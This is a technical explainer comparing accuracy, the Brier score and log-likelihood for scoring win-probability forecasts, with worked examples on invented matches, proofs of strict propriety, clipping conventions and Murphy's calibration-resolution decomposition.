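# Scoring Win-Probability Forecasts: the Brier Score and Log-Likelihood Compared

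## Win probabilities, and why accuracy cannot separate close models

A win-probability forecast is the chance, stated before a contest as a number between 0 and 1, that a named side will win. For example, "Arsenal, 70%" is a forecast of 0.7. Forecasts for other yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or whether a patient will recover, take the same form. Statisticians write the stated probability as p and the outcome as y, with y = 1 if the named side won and y = 0 if it lost. In sports that allow draws, y = 0 can cover both draws and losses.

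The Brier score and the log-likelihood are the usual measures for comparing forecasters who state such numbers. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, is the average squared difference between p and y. The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the forecaster gave to the actual outcomes. The two measures sometimes rank forecasters differently, which matters most when several models pick winners about equally well.

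Win probabilities can come from many kinds of model. Allen and Savala (2025), in *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models*, used several to predict Major League Baseball games. The easiest to understand finds the 150 past games most like the coming one and uses the share won by the home team as the forecast, so 105 home wins would give 70%. FiveThirtyEight, a news site that published probabilities for individual games, rated each team, raising the rating after a win and lowering it after a loss. Its model then adjusted for home advantage, travel, rest and the starting pitcher, and ran simulations to get a probability.

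*Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) starts from the premise that nobody could predict a result exactly, even with perfect knowledge of everything that affects it. A good forecast gets the probabilities right, which a forecast that only names the winner leaves out.

### What accuracy counts

Accuracy is the share of matches in which the side given more than 50% won. It is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores how far each forecast is from 50%.

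Suppose two forecasters name the same favourites in ten matches, and six of the favourites win. One forecaster gave every favourite 55%, the other 95%. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first forecaster's probabilities implied five or six wins, which was about right, while the second's implied nine or ten, which was far too many. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026), which tests language models on questions from a prediction market, uses the same two probabilities to show that 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction.

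Accuracy ignores the difference between a 55% and a 95% chance of winning, which matters a great deal to a bettor. The size of the probability also carries real information about the game, since Allen and Savala found that the probabilities from common baseball models are associated with the margin of victory.

Accuracy also varies little between competent models. If the better side has a 60% chance of winning, no model can do better than to pick that side and be wrong four times in ten. Competent models make the same pick in most matches, so any gap in their accuracy comes entirely from the matches where their picks differ. Those tend to be matches near 50%, where the result is close to a coin toss.

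Allen and Savala fitted five kinds of model to the 2001 to 2015 baseball seasons and tested them on 2016 to 2019. Picking the home team every time was right in 53.15% of games. The five fitted models scored between 61.08% and 62.94%. Two of them, the nearest-neighbour model and a neural network, scored 62.15% and 62.13%, a difference of two games in ten thousand. Allen and Savala regard accuracy as a valid measure here because home wins and home losses are nearly balanced, but they add measures that use the probabilities themselves because accuracy requires a fixed cut-off.

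*Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) compares several ranking models on held-out contests and likewise finds that they differ less in accuracy than in log-likelihood. One method, which orders the competitors so that as few results as possible contradict the order, does quite poorly on log-likelihood but matches or sometimes beats the other models on accuracy.

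Accuracy can even rank the wrong model higher. *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules* (2017) describes 400 simulated people whose yes-or-no outcomes came from a formula in which age and sex both had strong effects. A model using both had lower accuracy than one that left out sex. The article also points out that moving a forecast from 0.0001 below the cut-off to 0.0001 above it changes whether the match counts as correctly predicted, while moving one from 51% to 99% does not.

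Accuracy can also be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. *Forecast verification*, a guide by JWGFVR, a working group of weather-forecast specialists, includes an invented example in which a year of rain forecasts was right on 304 of 365 days, or 83%. It stayed dry on 260 of the 365 days, so a forecast of "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

Accuracy is the right measure for somebody who only has to name a winner and who loses the same amount by either mistake, but its use goes well beyond that case. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* reviewed practice at major machine-learning conferences and found that researchers relied mainly on accuracy and on a measure of how well a model ranks cases. Lorentzen (2025), in *SLEP025*, proposed that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, replace accuracy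 with a rescaled Brier score as the default score for its classifiers, but the project rejected the proposal.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule takes one stated probability and one outcome and returns a number. The scorer applies it to every match, averages the results, and ranks the forecasters by their averages. Some rules are rewards, where higher is better, and others are penalties, where lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses rewards, while *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) uses penalties, so a reader has to check the convention before comparing two tables.

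Accuracy is a scoring rule that gives one point if the side above 50% won and none if it lost. It gives forecasters no reason to state the right number. If a forecaster believes that a side has a 70% chance of winning, stating 70% has an expected score of 0.7, but so does stating 51% or 99%. Accuracy is a proper scoring rule because no answer has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, but it is not strictly proper because many other answers score equally well. Under a strictly proper rule, 70% would be the single best answer. Dimitriadis and colleagues show more generally that a rule of this type gives the same score to any two forecasts on the same side of its threshold.

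### Calibration, sharpness and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. In matches where the forecaster gives the named side a 70% chance, that side should win about 70% of the time. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the example of snow, which falls on 90% of the days when a calibrated forecaster announces a 90% chance of it.

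A single match cannot show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because a side with a 70% chance loses fairly often and nobody can look up the true probability afterwards. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an introduction based on a university mathematics department's World Cup prediction contests, therefore sorts forecasts into bins. The forecaster puts all the matches that seem to have approximately a 70% chance of a win into one bin and checks how many were won. With 20 matches in the bin, one expects 14 wins, but 12 or 16 would be quite ordinary luck.

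Sharpness and resolution both depend on the base rate, the share of all matches in which y = 1. Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities lie from the base rate, towards 0 or 1. Resolution is how far the actual win rates lie from the base rate when matches are grouped by stated probability. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish calibration, a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, from sharpness, a property of the forecasts alone.

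For example, a forecaster divides 40 matches into two groups of 20. The named side wins 16 matches in the first group and 8 in the second, so the win rates are 80% and 40%, and the base rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

- If the forecaster had stated 80% for the first group and 40% for the second, the forecasts are calibrated. They lie 20 points from the base rate, and so do the win rates, so sharpness and resolution are equal.
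- Stating 95% and 25% for the same two groups would have been sharper, at 35 points from the base rate. Resolution stays at 20 points, because the groups and their results have not changed, and calibration is gone.
- Stating 60% for all 40 matches would have been perfectly calibrated, with no sharpness and no resolution.

A forecast can be calibrated but uninformative on real data too. Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, studied 384 group-stage matches of the Champions League, European football's main club competition, and the home side won 167 of them. A forecast of 43.5% for every home side would have been calibrated but would not have distinguished one match from another. Such a forecast is still a useful baseline. Li and colleagues compare each language model with a forecaster who always gives the base rate, because a model that cannot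 beat that forecaster has extracted no useful information from the individual questions.

Some authors use "sharpness" differently. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) describes an older way of splitting up the Brier score, in which sharpness is the variation in outcomes among matches with the same forecast. This variation falls as resolution rises, so lower values are better.

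### Two meanings of "event"

From here on, an event is a group of matches that share conditions and that a tester withholds from a model until the model has to forecast them. This is close to what sports organisers mean by an event, which is a tournament. In probability theory, an event is something that may happen and that has a probability, such as a home win. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the word this way when they call y = 1 an event and y = 0 a non-event, and MacKay counts N matches as N events.

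The definition of an event depends on what the matches share. *Statistical enhanced learning for modeling and prediction tennis matches* (2025) treats each Grand Slam tournament as an event, while Allen and Savala use the season. *The life and death of football team runs* (2026), a study of how groups of players run together, uses the match date, holding out all the records from one date at a time for 47 dates.

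### One hundred invented matches

The following invented data cover 5 events of 20 matches each. In every event, 10 matches are close, with nearly equal sides, and 10 are lopsided. The named side is always the favourite, so y = 1 means that the favourite won.

| Event | Close matches won by the favourite | Lopsided matches won by the favourite | All matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
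| 2 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| 3 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| 4 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
| Total | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 78 of 100 |

The base rate is 78%. Event 5 had two upsets in lopsided matches, while the other four events had no upsets in such matches. This sometimes happens in real tournaments when an unfamiliar playing surface or a rule change disrupts the usual order.

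Three models forecast all 100 matches.

| | Close matches | Lopsided matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share won by the favourite | 60% | 96% | |
| Model A | 60% | 99.5% | 78% |
| Model B | 65% | 96% | 78% |
| Model C | 78% | 78% | 78% |

Every probability in the table is above 50%, so all three models pick the favourite every time and are right in the same 78 matches. They also have the same accuracy within each event, 80% in events 1 to 4 and 70% in event 5. Accuracy equals the base rate here only because the favourite is always the named side. In the baseball data, the base rate was about 53% and the fitted models' accuracy was about 62%.

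The models differ in their probabilities. Model A's probabilities exactly match the results in close matches, but its 99.5% for lopsided matches implies one upset in 200, and there were two in 50. Model B's probabilities match the results in lopsided matches but are five points too high for the favourites in close ones. Model C does not distinguish close matches from lopsided ones, but its forecasts are correct on average. They add up to 78 expected wins, the number that occurred, compared with 79.75 for model A and 80.5 for model B.

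We can fairly judge which of the three models is best only if none of their probabilities were based on the match results, and some of them match the results suspiciously well. Testers guard against this by fitting a model to some events and testing its forecasts on another. For the invented data, we assume that all three models' probabilities were fixed before the first match.

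## Computing the Brier score and the log-likelihood

Both scores can be worked out by hand from the stated probabilities p and the outcomes y.

### The Brier score

The Brier penalty for one forecast is the squared distance between p and y. If the named side wins, the penalty is (1 − p)², and if it loses, the penalty is p². A forecast of 70% therefore costs 0.3² = 0.09 after a win and 0.7² = 0.49 after a loss. For n matches,

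Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Kolassa points out in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the Brier score is the mean squared error, the usual measure for forecasts of quantities, applied to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting, where people had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that grading systems tempted forecasters to hedge, that is, to forecast whatever would score well instead of what they expected to happen, and wanted a score that would give them no reason to.

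Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so a 70% forecast of rain also counts as a 30% forecast of no rain. If the day stays dry, both forecasts are wrong by 0.7 and the penalty is 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. With two outcomes, the errors are always the same size, so Brier's score is twice the modern one and runs from 0 to 2. The paper's worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain, has a score of 0.19, or 0.095 by the modern formula.

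### The log-likelihood

The probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result is p if the named side won and 1 − p if it lost. For n matches,

log-likelihood = the sum of y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

log loss = −(log-likelihood) / n

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Because y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always 0. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the log-likelihood is at most 0, and a forecaster reaches 0 only by assigning a probability of 100% to every actual result.

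The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the likelihood, which is the probability the forecaster gave to all the results together. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to a side that wins and 90% to a side that loses. If the matches are independent, the likelihood is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Its logarithm is −2.66, the same as ln(0.7) + ln(0.1). The total is therefore the same whether the scorer adds up the scores for separate matches or scores them as one combined forecast, and MacKay notes that no other score has this property.

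The logarithmic score is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions*, a 1952 paper reprinted as Good (1992), he suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned its connection with information theory. The paper grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951.

The penalties for a single match are:

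| Stated probability | Brier, side wins | Brier, side loses | Log loss, side wins | Log loss, side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

A 50% forecast gets the same score whatever happens, so a forecaster who gives every match 50% always has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.693. If a model does worse than these coin-flip scores, forecasting 50% for every match would be better than using it.

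The Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, so it grows little between a failed 90% forecast and a failed 99% forecast. The log loss doubles between those two forecasts and has no upper limit.

### Conventions that cause mistakes

Published scores often look comparable when they are not. The log-likelihood is a sum, so it gets lower with every match. A model with a log-likelihood of −44 over 100 matches has done better per match than one with −40 over 60, since their mean log losses are 0.44 and 0.67. The scikit-learn function *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* returns the mean unless the user asks for the sum.

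The sign convention also varies. MacKay puts a minus sign in front of the Brier score so that higher is better for both scores, and a 50% forecast scores −0.25. Kolassa calls this the rarer convention for the Brier score. Negative scores usually mean that higher is better, and positive scores that lower is better.

Natural logarithms give a log loss in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One bit is 0.693 nats, so a log loss of 0.61 bits, or 0.42 nats, is better than one of 0.44 nats. With base-10 logarithms, a 50% forecast has a log loss of 0.301, which a reader expecting nats could mistake for an excellent score. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same number, so it cannot change a ranking within one table.

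Brier's factor of two still causes confusion because both versions of the score remain in use. Király and Qian's football study defines the score as a sum over all outcomes, as Brier did, while MacKay halves it. The documentation for scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* gives an example with four forecasts, 10%, 90%, 80% and 30%, where only the middle two events happened. The score is 0.0375 by default and 0.075 without halving. By default, the function halves the score for yes-or-no outcomes but not for three or more outcomes, so an analyst who switches from win/not-win to win/draw/loss also switches scales.

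The two measures can also rank forecasters differently when a match can end in a draw. In MacKay's example of an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, one forecaster gives 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins. The second forecaster has the better log loss, 0.60 against 0.69, because they gave the actual result a higher probability. But the halved Brier score over three outcomes is 0.19 for the first forecaster and 0.20 for the second, because it also depends on how they divided the remaining probability between the draw and the loss. If the scorer merges draws and losses into "Brazil did not win", the Brier scores become 0.25 and 0.20, and the second forecaster does better on both measures. With only two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so the measures cannot disagree for this reason.

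Scoring a few forecasts of 50% quickly shows which conventions a piece of software uses. A Brier score of 0.5 means it uses the original doubled form, a log loss of 1 means it uses bits, and a negative score means higher is better.

### Why both scores are strictly proper

Suppose the named side's true probability of winning is q and the forecaster states p. With probability q the side wins and the Brier penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it loses and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

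q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the match. The other term, (p − q)², is zero if p = q and positive otherwise. Only stating the true probability gives the best expected score, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

The expected log loss also splits into two parts:

−q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p) = H(q) + D(q, p)

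H(q) = −q ln(q) − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

H(q) is the entropy of the match, which measures how unpredictable the result is. It is highest at q = 0.5, where it equals 0.693, and falls to 0 as the result becomes certain. D(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, the extra loss from forecasting p when the true probability is q.

To prove that the log loss is strictly proper, we need to show that D(q, p) is positive unless p = q. The proof uses the fact that ln(x) is never greater than x − 1 and equals it only at x = 1. Reversing the fractions inside the logarithms turns D into −D, so

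−D(q, p) = q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is at most

q(p/q − 1) + (1 − q)((1 − p)/(1 − q) − 1) = (p − q) + (q − p) = 0

So D cannot be negative, and it is zero only when p/q = 1. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* hints at a different route. Setting the slope of the expected log loss to zero gives p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q), so the stated odds equal the true odds, which happens only when p = q.

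For a side with a true 70% chance of winning, the expected scores are:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 |

Because the match is uncertain, even a forecaster who reports the true probability expects a nonzero value for either score. The best possible expected Brier score is 0.21 here and 0.038 for a side with a 96% chance, so a low score may only mean that the matches were easy to predict. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different tournaments. Models have to forecast the same matches before anyone can rank them.

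The Kullback–Leibler divergence also has a meaning in betting. Suppose a bookmaker offers even money on a coin that a bettor knows will land heads 60% of the time. MacKay shows that the bettor's money grows fastest in the long run with a strategy called Kelly betting, which stakes a fraction 2q − 1 of it on heads at every toss, where q is the probability of heads. Here that fraction is 20%. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the bettor has 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5, times the starting amount. The natural logarithm of that growth is 0.020 per toss, which equals the divergence from the true 60% to the bookmaker's 50%.

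### What propriety does not guarantee

Under a strictly proper score, an honest forecaster has the best expected score but can easily lose over a few matches. If a side has a true 70% chance of winning a single match, a forecaster who says 90% beats one who says 70% whenever the side wins, which is 70% of the time. Over a series of such matches, the forecaster who says 90% gets the better Brier score only if the sides win more than 80% of them. The chance of that is about 15% over 10 matches and about 1% over 100.

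The guarantee also depends on what the forecasters want. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first may do better by stating false probabilities. Near the end of a tournament, a forecaster in second or third place can gain by making extreme forecasts and hoping to get lucky, while the leader can gain by being cautious. While leading the York department's first tournament, MacKay submitted much more cautious probabilities for the last few games than the calculated ones. The submitted probabilities turned out to be almost identical to the bookmakers', which the person in second place had been submitting all along. MacKay therefore recommends collecting all forecasts in advance and making any reward proportional to the score. A bonus for passing a threshold brings back the incentive to state false probabilities.

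### Absolute error is improper

Somebody who finds squaring arbitrary might prefer to average the plain distance between p and y. This absolute error looks harmless and is easier to explain, since a forecast of 70% costs 0.3 after a win and 0.7 after a loss. Its expected value is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q)

The expected error is a straight line in p, so its lowest value is at one end. With q = 0.6 it is 0.6 − 0.2p, which gives 0.48 for an honest forecast of 60% and 0.40 for a forecast of 100%. The best forecast is 100% whenever q is above 0.5 and 0% whenever q is below 0.5, so a forecaster who wants to score well has no reason to state a probability in between.

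In the hundred invented matches, the favourites won 78, so a forecaster who gave every favourite 100% would have a mean absolute error of 0.22. This forecaster would beat models A, B and C, whose errors are 0.262, 0.273 and 0.343, despite ignoring all uncertainty. The same forecaster's Brier score is also 0.22, but that is the worst of the four. Brier wrote in 1950 that a forecaster who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

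### Scoring the hundred matches

Model A gave every favourite 60% in close matches and 99.5% in lopsided ones, so its forecasts have only four possible penalties. The whole calculation fits in a small table:

| Result | Matches | Brier penalty each | Brier total | Log penalty each | Log total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, favourite won | 30 | 0.1600 | 4.80 | 0.5108 | 15.32 |
| Close, favourite lost | 20 | 0.3600 | 7.20 | 0.9163 | 18.33 |
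| Lopsided, favourite won | 48 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.24 |
| Lopsided, favourite lost | 2 | 0.9900 | 1.98 | 5.2983 | 10.60 |
| Total | 100 | | 13.98 | | 44.49 |

Dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.1398 and a log loss of 0.4449. The same calculation for the other models gives:

| | Brier score | Log-likelihood | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1398 | −44.49 | 0.4449 |
| Model B | 0.1405 | −42.32 | 0.4232 |
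| Model C | 0.1716 | −52.69 | 0.5269 |
| Coin flip | 0.2500 | −69.31 | 0.6931 |

All three models beat the coin flip on both scores, and model C is clearly the worst of the three. Accuracy does not distinguish them, since it was 78% for all three. The two scores rank A and B differently. A has the better Brier score by 0.0006, but B has the better log loss by 0.0217. The rankings differ because of the two upsets to which A had given a chance of only one in 200.

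These numbers are easier to interpret after simple conversions. The exponential of minus the log loss is the geometric mean, a kind of average, of the probabilities that a model assigned to the actual results. It is 64.1% for A, 65.5% for B, 59.0% for C and 50% for a coin flip. B's log-likelihood is 2.17 higher than A's, so B assigned the full set of 100 results a probability about 8.8 times as high as A did.

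Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. It is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so always forecasting 50% gets 50% and a perfect forecaster gets 100%. Model A gets 62.6%, B gets 62.5% and C gets 58.6%. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues use it for ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and language models. When they introduced the index, superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were at 70.6% and the best language models were at 67.9%, which correspond to Brier scores of about 0.086 and 0.103.

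### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

A forecast of 100% has a penalty of 0 under both scores if the side wins. If the side loses, the Brier penalty is 1, but the log penalty is −ln(0), which is infinite. One such failed forecast makes the log loss of the whole record infinite, however good the other forecasts were.

Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four organisations' forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts ranked third by Brier score, at 0.184, ahead of Trinity College Dublin's at 0.193. But the Korean forecasts had an infinite log loss, while Trinity's log loss was 0.587.

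A model can produce such a forecast without anyone believing the outcome is certain. The nearest-neighbour model for baseball gives 100% if the home team won all 150 of the similar past games. Rounding can also produce one. If model A published whole percentages, its 99.5% could become 99% or 100%. The Brier score would barely change, to 0.1397 or 0.1400, but the log loss would be 0.433 at 99% and infinite at 100%.

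MacKay cites Cromwell's rule, that forecasters should never state a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A modeller can follow it by adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to the past games, so that 150 wins out of 150 become 151 out of 152, or 99.3%.

When forecasters have not followed the rule, software usually steps in with clipping. It picks a small number ε, raises every probability below ε to ε, and lowers every probability above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The log loss is then always finite, but its value can depend heavily on ε. Suppose model A had stated 100% for all 50 lopsided matches, two of which the favourite lost:

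| Clipping constant ε | Model A's log loss with 100% in lopsided matches |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.475 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.655 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.027 |
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.057 |
| No clipping | Infinite |

With ε = 0.001, this version of model A beats model C, which has a log loss of 0.527. With ε = 10⁻¹⁵, it is much worse than a coin flip, and the two failed forecasts account for two thirds of its total penalty. The forecasts and results are the same in every row, so the Brier score, which needs no clipping, is 0.1400 throughout.

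The small constants in the table are all software defaults. According to its documentation, scikit-learn changed its default in version 1.2 from 10⁻¹⁵ to the machine precision of the numbers it receives, which is roughly the smallest relative difference the format can store. That is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 64-bit numbers and 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ for 32-bit numbers. Storing the same forecasts as 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers would therefore cut this model's log loss from 1.057 to 0.655. In the R package mlr3measures, *obs_logloss* still defaulted to 10⁻¹⁵ in April 2026.

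Scikit-learn's developers disagreed about whether to clip at all. In the discussion of *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* (jeremiedbb, 2024), the code change that removed the user's option to choose ε, one developer argued that a library should not modify users' probabilities, so a 0% forecast for an event that happened should score infinity. Another agreed in principle but suspected that other parts of the library might need a finite number. The project kept clipping at machine precision.

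Clipping keeps the score proper, though not strictly proper. When the true probability is between ε and 1 − ε, forecasting it still gives a better expected score than any other forecast. When the true probability is beyond one of these limits, all forecasts beyond that limit get the same score, so the true probability ties with them and no forecast has a better expected score.

Anyone who publishes a log loss should therefore report the clipping constant and how many forecasts it changed. If it changed none, as with the original models A, B and C, the constant does not affect the score. If it changed some and one of those forecasts was wrong, the reader needs the constant to reproduce the log loss or compare it with another model's.

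## Separating calibration from sharpness

Model C has the worst Brier score and log loss of the three invented models, even though its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it gave every favourite a 78% chance and 78% of them won. The reason isn't visible from either score alone, because each combines how well the stated probabilities match the win rates with how well the model separates likely wins from doubtful ones.

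The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these qualities in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

### Deriving the split

Matches with the same stated probability form a group. Group k has n_k matches, each with forecast p_k, and the named side won a share w_k of them. The base rate is w.

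In group k, a share w_k of the matches has the penalty (1 − p_k)² and the rest have p_k². The mean penalty is therefore

w_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − w_k)p_k² = (p_k − w_k)² + w_k(1 − w_k)

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be strictly proper, with the group's win rate in place of the true probability. Averaging over all matches, so that larger groups count for more, gives

Brier score = mean of (p_k − w_k)² + mean of w_k(1 − w_k)

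The first term is the miscalibration. To split the other term, note that the mean of w_k is the base rate w, and that the mean of w_k² is w² plus the variance of the win rates. So

mean of w_k(1 − w_k) = w(1 − w) − mean of (w_k − w)²

Here w(1 − w) is the uncertainty, the Brier score from forecasting the base rate w every time. The mean of (w_k − w)² is the resolution, the average squared distance of the groups' win rates from the base rate. Higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Weather forecasters usually call the miscalibration term "reliability", although lower values are better.

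In the invented data, the favourites won 60% of the close matches and 96% of the lopsided ones, and the base rate is 78%. The uncertainty is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716 for every model. Models A and B both give one probability to close matches and another to lopsided ones, so their groups are the same and both have a resolution of 0.18² = 0.0324. Model C has only one group, whose win rate is the base rate, so its resolution is 0.

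Model A is miscalibrated only in the lopsided matches, where its forecasts are 3.5 percentage points too high. These are half of all matches, so its calibration term is 0.035²/2 = 0.0006. Model B's forecasts are 5 points too high in the close matches, which are the other half, so its calibration term is 0.05²/2 = 0.0013.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
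| Model A | 0.0006 | 0.0324 | 0.1716 | 0.1398 |
| Model B | 0.0013 | 0.0324 | 0.1716 | 0.1405 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |

### The same split for the log loss

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way. Each score brings its own measure of distance between two probabilities and its own measure of uncertainty. For the Brier score these are the squared difference and w(1 − w). For the log loss they are the Kullback–Leibler divergence D and the entropy H:

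log loss = mean of D(w_k, p_k) − mean of D(w_k, w) + H(w)

The derivation follows the same route. The mean log penalty in group k is H(w_k) + D(w_k, p_k), and the mean of H(w_k) equals H(w) minus the mean of D(w_k, w). For the three models the result, in nats, is:

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0244 | 0.1064 | 0.5269 | 0.4449 |
| Model B | 0.0027 | 0.1064 | 0.5269 | 0.4232 |
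| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.5269 | 0.5269 |

Models A and B have the same resolution under either score, so the two scores rank them differently only because of the miscalibration term. That term is larger for model B under the Brier score, but about nine times as large for model A as for model B under the log loss.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a way to compute all three terms without the formulas. The analyst scores three sets of forecasts on the same matches: the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts in which each group's win rate replaces its stated probability, and the base rate for every match. The miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score. The resolution is the base-rate score minus the recalibrated score, and the uncertainty is the base-rate score itself. For model A, the three log losses are 0.4449, 0.4205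 and 0.5269, so the miscalibration is 0.0244 and the resolution is 0.1064. The method works with any score, including those without a convenient formula.

### A lower Brier score does not mean better calibration

A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, although people often say it does. Model C is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.0318 higher than model A's because it lacks A's 0.0324 of resolution.

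*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists this claim among five misreadings of the score in clinical research. In one simulation, 1,000 patients had true risks spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Forecasting each patient's true risk gave a median Brier score of 0.166. Adding ten percentage points to every forecast raised the median to 0.176, as did randomly adding ten points to some forecasts and subtracting ten from others.

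Murphy's terms distinguish these two sets of bad forecasts. Forecasts that are all ten points too high are miscalibrated but still separate the patients almost perfectly. The randomly shifted forecasts are close to calibrated but have lost resolution. Among patients given 50%, about half have a true risk of 40% and half a true risk of 60%, so about 50% of them have the outcome. An analyst who saw only the score of 0.176 could not tell which problem a model had.

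A low Brier score can also come from a small uncertainty term. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking, which had base rates of 7% and 26.3% in the underlying patient survey. Osteoporosis forecasts that were ten percentage points too high had a median Brier score of 0.064, while smoking forecasts equal to the true probabilities had 0.168. The uncertainty terms are 0.065 for osteoporosis and 0.194 for smoking, so most of the difference between the scores comes from the base rates.

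The effect also appears in real forecasts. Li and colleagues split the Brier score of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, on prediction-market questions from two periods. The answers to the older questions could have been in the model's training data.

| Questions settled | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
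| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The model's Brier score is better on the newer questions, even though the model was worse at separating them by outcome. Its calibration improved, and the outcomes were less evenly balanced, which made a good score easier to get. The model's advantage over a forecaster who always states the base rate shrank from 0.026 to 0.022.

Hoessly also warns against reading too much into scores at either end of the usual range. A Brier score of 0 requires forecasts of only 0% and 100% that are always right, which in practice suggests overfitting or an error in the data. A score close to the uncertainty term doesn't necessarily mean a model is useless, because forecasts that match the true probabilities will also score close to it if those probabilities all lie near the base rate. Such forecasts can even score worse than always forecasting the base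 rate, by chance. When the true probabilities ranged from 30% to 70%, this happened in 3% of simulated samples of 300 cases.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

On average, model A's probabilities are 19.75 points from the base rate, model B's are 15.5 points from it, and the win rates are 18 points from it. Model A is therefore sharper than the results justify, and model B is less sharp than it could be.

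Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, so the best forecast is the sharpest calibrated one. Murphy's split of the Brier score shows why this works for yes-or-no outcomes. With perfect calibration, the miscalibration term is zero and sharpness equals resolution, so any extra sharpness lowers the score.

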